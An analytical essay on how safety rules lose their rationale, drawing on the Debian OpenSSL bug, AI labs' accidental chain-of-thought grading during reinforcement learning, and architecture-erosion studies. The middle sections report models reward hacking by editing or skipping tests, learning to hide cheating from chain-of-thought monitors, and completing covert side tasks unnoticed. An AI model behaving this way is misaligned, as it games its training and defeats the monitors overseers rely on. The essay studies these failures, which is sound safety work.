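# Preserving the reasons behind safety decisions in AI engineering organizations

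## What does it mean to lose the reason for a safety rule?

Preserving the reasons behind safety decisions is an old problem in software engineering. Engineers build rules into systems that could hurt people. For example, an infusion pump must not deliver more than a set dose in an hour, and a server must not write passwords to its log. Somebody worked out what would go wrong without each rule. Years later, that person may have left and the design document may be out of date. An engineer tidying the code may then delete the line that enforces the rule because it seems to do nothing. Companies that train large AI models have the same problem with their rules about how training may work.

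A *safety constraint* is a rule that a system or its development must follow to prevent a named harm. Keeping passwords out of the log is a safety constraint, unlike indenting code with four spaces, because a thief who got the log could otherwise get into the accounts. *Design rationale* means the reasons for a design decision, including the alternatives the designers rejected and the assumptions they made.

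A *silent drop* happens when a safety constraint ceases to hold without anyone having decided to give it up. Engineers can discuss a change in public, log it and ship it, and still drop a constraint silently if none of them knew that the change affected one. In a deliberate, recorded reversal, somebody who knows the rule and its reason decides that the rule no longer applies or is too burdensome, and writes that down. A colleague who thinks the decision is wrong can then find it, see who made it and argue against it. After a silent drop there is no decision to find, and the first sign of trouble may be the harm the constraint was meant to prevent.

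### From hazard to code

A hazard leads to a constraint, engineers implement the constraint in code or in a procedure, and a recorded reason links the code to the hazard. For the pump, the hazard is an overdose, the constraint is a limit in millilitres per hour, the code is a comparison that runs before the motor turns, and the record is a comment beside that comparison.

Each link can break separately. If the hospital starts buying the drug at double strength, the volume limit still holds exactly, but the patient gets an overdose because the constraint no longer matches the hazard. If a programmer adds a second routine that drives the motor and leaves out the comparison, the constraint is still documented, but only one of the two routines enforces it. The explanation may also be in a design document that nobody who opens the source file would think to look for, so the comparison looks unnecessary.

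A recorded reason therefore protects a constraint only under four conditions:

1. Recorded: somebody wrote the reason down, somewhere that outlasts their own time on the project.
2. Found: the person making a change comes across the reason at the moment of change, without having to know beforehand that it exists.
3. Current: the reason still fits the system and the hazard as they are now.
4. Enforced: something stops a change that breaks the constraint, or at least raises an alarm. It could be a failing test or a reviewer with the power to refuse.

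Enforcement alone can keep a safety rule in place for a while. A failing test will stop an engineer who doesn't know why the test exists, but the same engineer, when tired or rushed, may decide to fix the test instead of the code.

### The Debian OpenSSL change

A well-documented silent drop took place in 2006 in Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of software packages. A package's maintainer may change the original ("upstream") code before Debian ships it. One package is OpenSSL, a library that other programs use to encrypt traffic and make secret keys.

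OpenSSL needs unpredictable numbers to make keys that nobody can guess. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) explains that the library keeps a pool of unpredictability, or entropy, as a running hash, a computation that scrambles everything fed into it. The function RAND_add feeds bytes into the pool, and RAND_bytes draws random output from it. In 2006 both functions contained the same line, `MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`, which mixes the contents of a buffer into the hash.

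In RAND_add, the buffer holds seed material from the calling program, typically bytes from the operating system's own source of randomness. All seed material enters the generator through that line. In RAND_bytes, the buffer is where the output will go. OpenSSL mixed in whatever was already in that memory before overwriting it, on the theory that this could do no harm and might help a little. Cox considered the practice mostly wishful thinking. The constraint was that seed material given to RAND_add must reach the pool, because otherwise keys would be guessable. Meeting it depended on one line of code, and a matching but harmless line appeared further down the same file.

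In April 2006 a Debian user reported that Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors, printed warnings about uninitialised memory whenever a program used OpenSSL. Kurt Roeckx, the Debian maintainer, traced the warnings to the two identical lines. Cox reconstructed why both lines looked like the cause. The warnings reached `MD_Update` through several callers, and the line in RAND_add was the only code those callers shared. OpenSSL's developers had also provided a switch, named PURIFY after a similar commercial tool, that turned off the copy in RAND_bytes for debugging, so the other copy seemed expendable too. The user who filed the report had proposed a correct fix, but Roeckx rejected it. He reasoned, plausibly but wrongly, that because so many callers set off the warning, the fault had to be in RAND_add.

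On 1 May he wrote to openssl-dev, a mailing list of the OpenSSL project, quoted both lines with their line numbers, and suggested commenting them out. "But I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (random number generator), he added. He thought the pool might receive less entropy. He did not say which functions the lines were in.

Two substantive replies came within half a day. The first was from Ulf Möller, who wrote from an openssl.org address and was a member of the OpenSSL team, though not of its core, as *Security Flaws in Free Software* (2008) noted in a correction. Möller thought that the uninitialised data contributed little entropy and wrote: "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." The second reply came from outside the team. Its writer had built OpenSSL on Debian with the PURIFY switch on and seen no warnings at all, which pointed to a remedy that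 would have left the intake alone. But this writer, too, favoured dropping the uninitialised memory. (*Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017), a paper on machine-checked cryptographic code, has the Debian developer getting no response from the list. That is wrong, and it matters, because silence might have made him more careful than a yes did.)

The meaning of the yes is still open to dispute. A reader of Cox's post objected that helping with debugging is far from approval for production use, and Cox conceded that he had missed that reading of the thread. In *The perils of security tools*, Laurie (2008) argued for the OpenSSL team that Debian should have sent its patch upstream, where the team would have laughed and then explained what a terrible idea it was. His rule was never to fix a bug you don't understand. In *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, Edge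 (2008) agreed about the patch and thought it was probably unclear to the list's readers that Roeckx meant to change what Debian shipped. Edge had less patience with Laurie's complaint that openssl-dev was the wrong place to ask. OpenSSL's support page described it as the list for discussing development of the library, and the address Laurie preferred appeared nowhere in the project's documentation.

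On 4 May Roeckx logged the change in the package's Debian changelog, explaining that it kept uninitialised data out of the generator and stopped Valgrind's errors in unrelated code. At first the edit apparently had no effect because the modified file was in the wrong directory, so the changelog described a change that the shipped library did not contain. He moved the file to the right directory four and a half months later, in the version of 17 September 2006, which the security advisory *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008) lists as the first vulnerable version.

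After the edit, nothing that callers passed to RAND_add reached the pool. The function kept raising its estimate of the pool's entropy, so the built-in check that makes RAND_bytes return an error when entropy runs low did not trigger. OpenSSL also mixed in the process ID, the number that the operating system gives each running program, and this was about the only thing that still varied. The process ID had 32,767 possible values, so there were 32,767 possible keys of any given type and size, or about 15 bits of unpredictability. An attacker could generate them all in advance and try them one by one.

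Luciano Bello found the flaw in 2008. According to comments under Cox's post, he found it by accident when he needed a lot of prime numbers and kept getting repeats. The advisory of 13 May told users to replace every key generated on Debian systems by the September 2006 version of OpenSSL or a later one. Systems that had never run Debian were also exposed, because users had copied their weak public keys onto them (Edge, 2008, *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*).

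### Which conditions failed

Someone had recorded a reason, but for the wrong line. Weimer (2008), in *The perils of security tools*, found the uninitialised memory mentioned in the manual page for a function that eventually calls the one containing the harmless copy. The source code had no comment about it at the copy itself. None of these accounts reports a note beside the intake line explaining that the generator depended on it. The line probably seemed too obvious to need one, since it does exactly what its function's name describes. But Roeckx saw it as line 247 in a tool's output, next to line 467, which looked the same.

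The second condition failed even though he went looking. The people on the list could have supplied the reason, but his question lacked the context that would have reminded them of it. Cox suspected that whoever answered had not opened the file, though opening it might not have been enough. Hudson (2008), in *The actual change*, admitted to missing the problem on a first reading of the patch, even after the announcement that it was a disaster. A diff, the usual display of a change, shows the altered lines with a few lines around them, and here those surrounding lines looked alike too.

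The reason for feeding seed material into the pool was as good in 2006 as when the line was written, so an outdated reason was not the problem.

Debian did have some enforcement. On 15 May 2006, eleven days after logging the edit, Roeckx made the package's build fail if OpenSSL's regression tests failed. The weakened library still shipped in September. Cox explained that tests of randomness would not have helped, because the output within a single process still looked perfectly random. The only problem was that another machine had a good chance of producing the same output. If process IDs were evenly spread, about 213 keys from different machines would give even odds of a duplicate (1.18 times the square root of 32,767), but nobody was comparing keys across machines. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught the bug.

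That seems too pessimistic, because a test could start the generator twice with the same process ID and different seed material, and fail if the two outputs matched. Writing such a test requires knowing that seed material must affect the output, which is the constraint itself. OpenSSL's tests evidently checked other things. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* argues that a machine-checked proof would probably have prevented the failure. Part of the argument is that people would presumably be less casual about editing a file marked as verified. The mathematical part holds only if whoever edits the file reruns the proof afterwards.

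Debian's handling of the other, harmless line shows what a deliberate reversal looks like. When Debian restored the seeding in May 2008, it left the line in RAND_bytes disabled. By 2010, a comment at that spot in OpenSSL's source explained that the buffer served as a small source of entropy and might trigger warnings from Purify or Valgrind. Debian's patch from December of that year disables the line beside that comment. When someone questioned the patch in 2013, citing a demonstration involving recycled process IDs, Roeckx (2013) replied in *Valgrind patch leftovers* that the question came up from time to time and that there was nothing wrong with the patch. He may have been wrong, but he knew which line he was leaving out and what it had been for.

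### How an AI lab trains a model

The AI lab safety rules most relevant here concern training. After a language model has learned to predict text, a lab usually trains it further by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A *training environment* is the task and its surroundings, such as a small code repository with a bug and the tools to edit the files. The *reward code* turns each attempt into a score. It may just run the repository's tests, or it may also call a *grader*, which Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes as a language model that reads the transcript of an attempt and produces a score that feeds into the reward.

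Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the *chain of thought* (CoT), helps people understand what a model is doing. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes an agent that was given the task of repairing a small code repository. Its chain of thought showed that it was *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task the designers intended.

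*CoT grading* means letting the training reward depend on that reasoning text. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI called it one of the clearest risks to monitoring, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning reads may learn to write misleading reasoning. The chain from hazard to constraint to code has the same structure as OpenSSL's. The hazard is a model whose stated reasoning hides what it is doing, and the constraint is that the reward must not depend on the chain of thought. The code might be a single line that strips the reasoning out of a transcript before it goes to the grader.

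An engineer puzzled by a grader's odd scores might find that line and change it to pass the full transcript. The grader would have more information, its scores might well improve, and training would continue without an error message. When several teams write environments for the same model, each with its own reward code, the rule has to survive such edits in all of them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally exposed chains of thought to the reward.

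Such a mistake can spread through shared code. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) attributes the exposure in Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models to one technical error that went unnoticed for a long time. This suggests that the three models shared training code, much as Ubuntu inherited Debian's broken random number generator.

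New models also follow one another quickly, which leaves little time to rediscover why a line of training code is there. *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a 2026 commentary, mentions in a scheduling note that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had just come out and OpenAI's Astra was expected soon. This is only limited evidence of the pace, but each new model is an opportunity to change the training code.

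It is harder to show that AI labs in particular lose the reasons for safety rules through staff turnover. There is some testimony about ordinary software companies. In a May 2008 comment on Cox's post, Justin Mason said he had worked at firms that handed ageing products to new graduates who had no contact with the original developers. Researchers call the resulting loss *knowledge vaporization*, and it can happen at any lab whose engineers move on. Roeckx, by contrast, had a mailing list where people who knew the code could still answer him.

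## How have AI labs broken their own safety rules by accident?

In the best-documented accidents, AI labs broke the rule against grading a model's chain of thought. A model whose reward depends on its reasoning can satisfy the grader either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

### The experiment behind the rule

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much reading a model's chain of thought helps a monitor catch reward hacking, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, monitor a more capable model as it trained on coding tasks. The more capable model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the testing software skip them. A simple text search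 finds both hacks afterwards, so the researchers knew what GPT-4o should have flagged. GPT-4o caught 60% of these hacks when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought.

The researchers then made a monitor part of the reward. They trained a less advanced model to repair small codebases and instructed it not to edit the tests, but left it able to do so. An attempt counted as cheating if the code passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid the model's changes to the tests. Under the ordinary reward, the model cheated more as training went on, and its reasoning openly described the cheating. By halfway through training, GPT-4o caught almost all of the cheating from the reasoning alone.

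In another training run, the model had to pass the tests and avoid triggering the monitor. This model cheated less and wrote more honest solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating. In one example, the model weighs a few strategies in its reasoning, lists some files to look at, and then edits a test so that it passes trivially.

This rule is easy to break with good intentions because the benefits appear before the harm. Early in training, the model under pressure from the monitor produced more genuine solutions than the model without it, and cheated no more often. Its cheating rose later, starting about a quarter of the way through training in one comparison where the monitor also filtered both models' answers. Baker and colleagues could see this because they had built tasks in which a program could recognise cheating, which is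 hard to do for training tasks in general.

Accidental grading at a lab will usually put less pressure on the model's reasoning than this experiment did. To earn the reward in the experiment, the model had to get past a monitor that checked for cheating, whereas a grader that is shown the reasoning by mistake may be scoring something unrelated. The monitor also had no access to the model's actions, which made crude cheating easy to hide. The experiment shows that grading the chain of thought can ruin its value as evidence, but it doesn't establish how much grading is safe.

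Baker and colleagues suggested that labs may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep its reasoning readable, which they called a "monitorability tax". They also described a grey area in OpenAI's own practice. OpenAI used the monitor's flags to decide which faulty training environments to repair. Cheating that the monitor missed could still earn reward, so the repairs may have very slightly encouraged concealed cheating. The researchers had found no evidence of this effect, but people who agree on the rule could still disagree about whether such repairs break it.

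### Three exposures at Anthropic

Anthropic had not yet settled on the rule in the summer of 2025, when it asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review a draft report. The report argued that its model Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that the model had received no negative reward for reasoning about deception, reward hacking or other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. METR's request for details prompted Anthropic to investigate further. Anthropic found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR also interviewed one employee to cross-check the checklist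 and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

In the finished report, Anthropic (2025) said that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic had no strict policy against this, and it described "internal miscommunications" that became clear only when METR asked. Because the company had never firmly adopted the constraint, this was not quite a case of silently dropping one. The training still mattered because Anthropic's argument rested partly on the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that the model might have learned not to write about misaligned goals, especially under this kind of training pressure. METR considered the objection significant, though it agreed that the overall risk was very low.

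METR recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on models' reasoning. By October 2025, Anthropic had moved away from such pressure in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely somewhat more on their reasoning in later assessments. METR cited Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 as a public account of how the company had dealt with the problem. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a post about the exercise, the company also said that working with the reviewers had helped change how it trained models.

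By the time Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, Anthropic had already changed its practice and explained why, but two errors in the model's training still broke the rule. Redwood Research put the smaller error at under 0.01% of samples, but thought these might plausibly have affected the model's behaviour because they were concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic noticed this error and, according to Redwood, disclosed it in the Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026).

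The other error was apparently still undetected. Anthropic disclosed it on 7 April 2026 in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to a limited group of customers. The technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos's reinforcement learning episodes. It affected only training on operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score how good a response is.

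The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research later gave the 8% figure for all three models, but Anthropic stated it only for Mythos. Anthropic had already found and reported one leak in the training of Opus 4.6 but had missed this one. Redwood argued that the first discovery should have led Anthropic to rework its process, at least for chain-of-thought exposure. The argument is persuasive because Anthropic already knew what kind of mistake to look for.

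Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had changed how Mythos reasons, but thought it plausible that it had affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down. In SHADE-Arena, a test where a model must complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, earlier models had succeeded about 0% of the time when they wrote long chains of thought, while Mythos succeeded about 3.8% of the time. The exposed training may have contributed to this increase, as may the large general improvement in ability between the models. Mythos may also have inherited the behavior, because it had learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

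In a different test, Anthropic replaced Mythos's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model did no worse. This is good evidence that Mythos's exact wording did not carry hidden information, at least in mathematics. But a model that had learned to leave things out of its reasoning could also pass this test.

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos did not rely heavily on the reasoning text, and the company had little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. Redwood therefore did not treat the exposures as typical of Anthropic's safety work, and thought the company tried harder with the parts of its plan that mattered more to it. Anthropic was blunter, writing that the errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos reflected "a standard of rigor that would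 be insufficient for more capable future models".

### OpenAI finds the same mistake

Redwood praised OpenAI in its post about Anthropic for seemingly keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure. Redwood had heard that some people at OpenAI were putting a lot of effort into this. But in May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had been able to read the chain of thought during part of the reinforcement learning for several of its recent models.

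Redwood Research, which reviewed an early draft of the disclosure, said OpenAI had built a system to detect chain-of-thought grading automatically and then run it on past training. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The grader that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts.

OpenAI then looked for damage. It compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how useful a model's reasoning is to a monitor, and the score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded chains of thought to see how much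 grading it takes to change them. All but one of these experiments used more graded samples than the training of any of the released models, and the properties they measured did not change substantially.

OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

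These tests could still miss small effects. Graders that cannot read the reasoning already disagree with each other when their instructions are reworded slightly. If they disagree 3% of the time, a grader that reads the reasoning and gives a different score in 1% of cases would not stand out. In the reviewer's hypothetical example, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those attempts. The model could learn during training to stop mentioning the goal, and the monitorability score would not change because the rest of the model's reasoning would stay the same.

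Redwood mistakenly gave the share of training involved in this scenario as 1.5 in 10,000. 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000, so the pressure would be ten times weaker than the review implies. The larger figure fits the 1% disagreement that OpenAI's comparison could have missed. The reviewer guessed that the whole training run might have contained ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), in which case up to 1.5 billion of them would have been affected.

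The size of the run matters because a small slice of a huge run can still be a lot of training. The reviewer thought it plausible that even this slice exceeded the amount of reinforcement learning in almost all research on how quickly monitorability decays. The corrected figure makes that less certain for the power-seeking scenario. OpenAI did not publish the scale of its training because the information is commercially sensitive. Its deliberate grading experiments partly address the concern, but they measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and rare remarks about a model's goals might change at a different speed.

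The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed remarks of this kind. If it had, the chain of thought would probably still show the model planning a damaging action, but OpenAI would have lost early evidence that the model had bad goals. Later models trained on that model's outputs might also learn to leave out such remarks.

How reassuring all this is depends partly on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Its staff answered the reviewer's most important questions by adding information to the post, but some statements still relied on evidence they did not share. The reviewer called the post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects OpenAI of choosing its evidence to look good.

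One can also argue that CoT grading gets too much attention. Training that rewards only a model's final answers can still change how it reasons, and models trained on earlier models' text can inherit their habits. The reviewer thought either effect might well matter more than a small amount of accidental grading. Ryan Greenblatt, also at Redwood, suspected that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, and that the accidents were not the main cause. One likelier cause was that Claude sometimes does its thinking in its visible output, which training does reward. If so, a lab could follow the constraint perfectly and still produce a model whose reasoning hides what it is doing.

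### Why the rule failed

Of the labs that broke this rule, OpenAI was the least likely to have done so because it had lost the reason for it. Its own researchers had published the reason fourteen months before the disclosure, and some of its staff were apparently working to keep the rule. The engineer who connected a particular grader may still not have had the reason in mind, since Redwood's review does not explain how the graders came to receive the reasoning. But the reason was already public and up to date, so it is hard to see how a better document would have helped.

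Unclear priorities explain the Opus 4 error well, since Anthropic more or less said so, but they explain the later errors less well because the company had changed its practice by then. Redwood left open the possibility that the miscommunication had continued, and that the people building training environments had never heard that the reward should not depend on the model's reasoning.

Redwood Research favoured another explanation, though it described its account of events inside Anthropic as wild speculation. It suggested that many groups were building training environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the chain of thought, and that nobody was responsible for making sure none did. This may be right, but Anthropic described the Mythos exposure as a single technical error. One error that appears in office tasks, computer use and science problems looks more like a fault in shared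 code than separate mistakes by several teams. Both explanations could also hold, if several teams copied the same faulty code and nobody was checking all of it.

There is a stronger case that missing checks were to blame. Before training Mythos, Anthropic screened its environments for reward hacks, mismatches between a task's instructions and its reward, and anything that might encourage a model to seek power. During training it monitored the model's behaviour, and in a test a key part of that monitoring caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. As Anthropic describes them, these checks cover what an environment rewards and what the model does in it. An environment whose grader reads the reasoning and gives sensible scores could pass them all. To catch the error, somebody had to look at the text the reward code was receiving. OpenAI found its own cases of CoT grading once it had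 software that checked for it directly.

Such a check need not take much work. Redwood estimated that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood is an outsider and has not seen the systems involved, so its estimates may be too low. But even if the process had taken ten times as long, it would have been well worth the effort if it had kept Mythos's reasoning out of the reward.

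Redwood also thought that reading 100 random reward inputs would probably have revealed the 8% error, if the reader knew that the chain of thought should not be there. To anyone else, a transcript that included the reasoning would look complete and correct. Writing the test that OpenSSL lacked would also have required knowing the constraint.

OpenAI's detector covers one rule, and a training process can break others just as easily without anyone noticing. For example, Anthropic tries to keep its safety tests out of training, because a model trained on a test may do well on it without behaving well elsewhere. Yet Anthropic reported that Opus 4's training data had included some examples, a number it called negligible, from a data generator also used for evaluation. Early versions of Opus 4 also sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because their training data included published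 transcripts from Anthropic's research on deceptive models. Redwood's reviewer thought the detector might well solve OpenAI's CoT grading problem, but was more worried about whether labs could catch the next such mistake before it affected several models.

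## What do studies of architecture erosion show about why rules decay?

AI labs have disclosed only a handful of accidents, and outsiders have seen little of the code involved. Ordinary software has a much longer record. For decades, software engineers have seen code begin to violate its design rules, a problem researchers have called *architecture erosion* since 1992.

A system's architecture is its division into parts and the rules for how those parts may use each other. In an online shop, for example, the designers may decide that only one module, the storage layer, is allowed to read the customer database. A programmer with a deadline then writes a page that reads the database directly. The page works, but it breaks the rule. Erosion is the gap between the intended architecture and the actual code, and it grows as such shortcuts accumulate. Many of these rules only keep the code easy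 to maintain. But if the storage layer also checks who is asking for the data, the rule is a safety constraint, and the new page may show one customer another customer's address.

*Understanding software architecture erosion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 73 studies published between 2006 and 2019 and found four views of what erosion is. Thirty studies describe it as code that violates the intended design. Nine describe it as damage to the system's internal structure, six as a decline in the system's quality, and three as growing difficulty in changing the system. A silent drop is closest to the first view. Li and colleagues use "intended design" to mean the design that people want now, which may differ from the one they first wrote down, so a rule that engineers have openly retired cannot erode.

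Erosion and silent drops still differ in two ways. Erosion can be deliberate, as when the programmer knows about the storage layer but is in a hurry. Li and colleagues also leave out violations that last only a version or two. That makes sense if the worry is that a system will become expensive to maintain, but less sense for safety. A single training run with a faulty grader could produce a model that has learned to leave things out of its reasoning, and fixing the code afterwards does not change that model.

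### How researchers detect erosion

The most direct method is to compare the code with a model of the intended design, and 25 of the 73 studies proposed some version of this. In *reflexion modelling*, an engineer lists the system's parts and the permitted connections between them, assigns each source file to a part, and then compares this model with the connections in the code. A *divergence* is a connection that exists in the code but not in the design, such as the shop page reading the database. An *absence* is a connection in the design that the code lacks.

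Debian's edit to OpenSSL created a sort of absence, because seed material no longer reached the pool. But such models usually show modules or classes, and the missing connection was one line inside one function. The comparison would have revealed it only if someone had modeled the random number generator in unusual detail.

Someone also has to know the intended design. Nine of the 73 studies reported difficulty matching source code to the parts of an architecture, partly because documentation was missing or developers had left. The method therefore works worst where a team has already lost that knowledge.

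A second method uses a system's version history and needs no model of the intended design. *An Empirical Study of Architectural Change in Open-Source Software Systems* (Le, Behnamghader and colleagues, 2015) tracked how the architecture of 14 systems changed across several hundred versions. Researchers can also count *architectural smells*, which are warning signs such as two modules that each depend on the other. Dividing the count by the number of lines of code makes versions of different sizes comparable. If the result keeps rising, the structure is probably getting worse. But these measurements don't show whether anyone decided on the change, so a team that deliberately makes two modules depend on each other may get the same score as one that does so by accident.

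In two of the 73 studies, researchers tried to track the design decisions themselves. One approach finds the code that implements a decision and keeps developers informed about that decision. This approach comes closest to meeting the second condition, that the person making a change should come across the reason.

In *Architectural Degradation*, Ahmad, Su and colleagues (2026) counted 277 approaches to measuring erosion, 357 metrics and 238 tools in 284 sources, with a strong focus on structure. They also counted 395 proposed remedies, but researchers had made less progress on effectively repairing the problems they detected than on measuring erosion.

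### What reviewers noticed in OpenStack

A third method is to read what developers write when they review each other's code changes. Li, Soliman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews* for Nova and Neutron, two large parts of OpenStack, which is open-source software for running cloud computing services. Nova manages virtual servers, and Neutron manages the networks between them. Reviewers left about 309,000 comments on changes to the two projects between 2014 and 2018.

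Li and colleagues searched these comments for words such as "violation" and "layer" and found 20,211 comments. They added a random sample of 1,063 comments that contained none of their keywords. They checked all 21,274 by hand and identified 502 about erosion, in 472 discussion threads. The most common symptom was a violation of the intended design, which appeared in 75 threads, followed by duplicated functionality in 73 and circular dependencies between modules in 56.

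In one exchange, a reviewer called a line a "layering violation" and supplied the correct line, and the developer answered "Done". The reviewer enforced the rule, but the quoted exchange does not include the reason for keeping the layers separate. Catching the next violation will again depend on a reviewer remembering the rule.

Li and colleagues concluded that developers and reviewers had addressed 89.6% of the symptoms. This figure is generous because it includes 111 changes that never went into the code. Most of those had failed automated tests, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone acted on the reviewer's comment. Of the 361 changes that did go in, developers fixed the problem in 312, which is a decent record. The other 49, about one in seven, went in with the problem unfixed even though somebody had pointed it out in writing.

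The study cannot show how much erosion the reviewers missed, and even the number of comments they made about erosion is uncertain. The random sample of comments without a keyword contained seven about erosion. If the same proportion holds for all 289,100 such comments, the keyword search missed about 1,900 comments on erosion, nearly four times as many as it found. Because this estimate is based on only seven examples, the true number could easily be half or twice that. Reviewers probably raised erosion in roughly 1% of their comments.

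Comments about erosion also became rarer over the five years, both in number and as a share of all comments. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the architecture was becoming stable, and they may well be right. But such comments would also decline if the people who knew the intended design had left the project and the remaining reviewers no longer recognised violations. Li and colleagues themselves suggested that reviewers seldom discuss architecture partly because they may not know it well.

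A follow-up, *Warnings* (Li, Liang and Avgeriou, 2022), looked only at violations. It covered four projects over seven years, adding two from Qt, a toolkit for building graphical interfaces. Of the 21,583 comments that contained a keyword, 606 were about violations. Developers restructured or removed the code in about 90% of cases and ignored a few of the warnings. So when a reviewer recognises a broken rule and says so, developers usually change the code.

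### What people blame

Of the 73 papers in the mapping study, 47 name at least one cause of erosion. Li and colleagues sorted these causes into 13 categories. They found technical causes in 34 papers, including harmful changes and shortcuts taken to save time. They found non-technical causes in 18, including poor training, poor communication and knowledge vaporization.

In *Understanding Architecture Erosion*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked practitioners the same question. They searched six online developer communities, including Stack Overflow, and kept 80 posts about erosion. They then contacted 38 participants in those discussions. Thirteen of them filled in a questionnaire or gave an interview, and one did both. The posts and answers together contained 127 mentions of a cause of erosion.

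| Cause | Studies naming it (of 47) | Practitioners' mentions (of 127) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes as the system evolves | 17 | 22 |
| Technical debt (shortcuts taken to save time) | 13 | 11 |
| Knowledge vaporization | 11 | 9 |
| Changing or conflicting requirements | 11 | 9 |
| Growing complexity | 8 | 7 |
| Flaws in the original design | 7 | 15 |
| Poor communication | 4 | 8 |

The table leaves out "architecture violation", the cause named in the most studies (18), since citing it is close to saying that rules decay because people break them.

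Knowledge vaporization is a common explanation for erosion, but not the most common. Nearly all of the 11 studies that name it attribute it to missing or incomplete documentation, and only two mention developer turnover. It is also hard to separate from poor understanding. Li and colleagues first classified one passage about developers' lack of architectural knowledge as knowledge vaporization, then moved it to a separate category for poor understanding. Fifteen of the 47 studies, about a third, name at least one of knowledge vaporization, poor understanding and poor communication. That share is a fairer estimate of how often researchers attribute erosion to people not knowing something they needed to know.

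Harmful changes can have the same cause. Practitioners said the side effects of a change were hard to anticipate because developers couldn't fully understand which functions it would affect. Technical debt is different because a developer who takes a shortcut under deadline pressure may already know the rule. A written reason might make that developer hesitate, but a check that blocks the change would be more reliable.

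All these figures count how often people mention a cause, which is a poor guide to how much damage it does. The practitioners were people who already talked about erosion online. Sixty of the 73 studies had only academic authors, and a researcher who has built a documentation tool has some incentive to blame missing documentation. But lost knowledge is easy to undercount. A developer who never knew that a rule existed can't report having forgotten it, and will probably describe the result as a bad change.

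### What leaves with the developers

*Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) summarises earlier work in which projects with very high turnover risked losing up to five times the expected amount of knowledge. That work assumed that developers gained knowledge of a file only by writing some of it.

That probably makes the loss look too large, because people also learn from reviewing code. Separate studies at Google and Microsoft found that reviewing doubled the number of files a developer knew. When the 2023 paper also counted reviewers' knowledge, the risk from turnover fell. This is encouraging because most teams already review code.

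But someone can know a file without knowing why each line is there. A reviewer could approve twenty changes to a file without ever having to ask why one old line exists. If the only person who knew the reason has left, the file still counts as known. The real loss of design reasons could therefore be larger or smaller than these measurements suggest.

*Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022) cites research linking orphaned code, meaning code whose developers have left, to more defects. Projects that lose many developers often have other problems, so departures may not explain all the extra defects. The paper also describes interviews with 27 practitioners and managers at three companies, which found that former developers are sometimes still available to pass on what they know. But an engineer who has left one AI lab for a rival is unlikely to be free to discuss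 the old lab's training code.

Turnover and erosion can also reinforce each other. A few practitioners in the study by Li and colleagues said that working on badly eroded code drives developers away, and those who leave take more knowledge with them.

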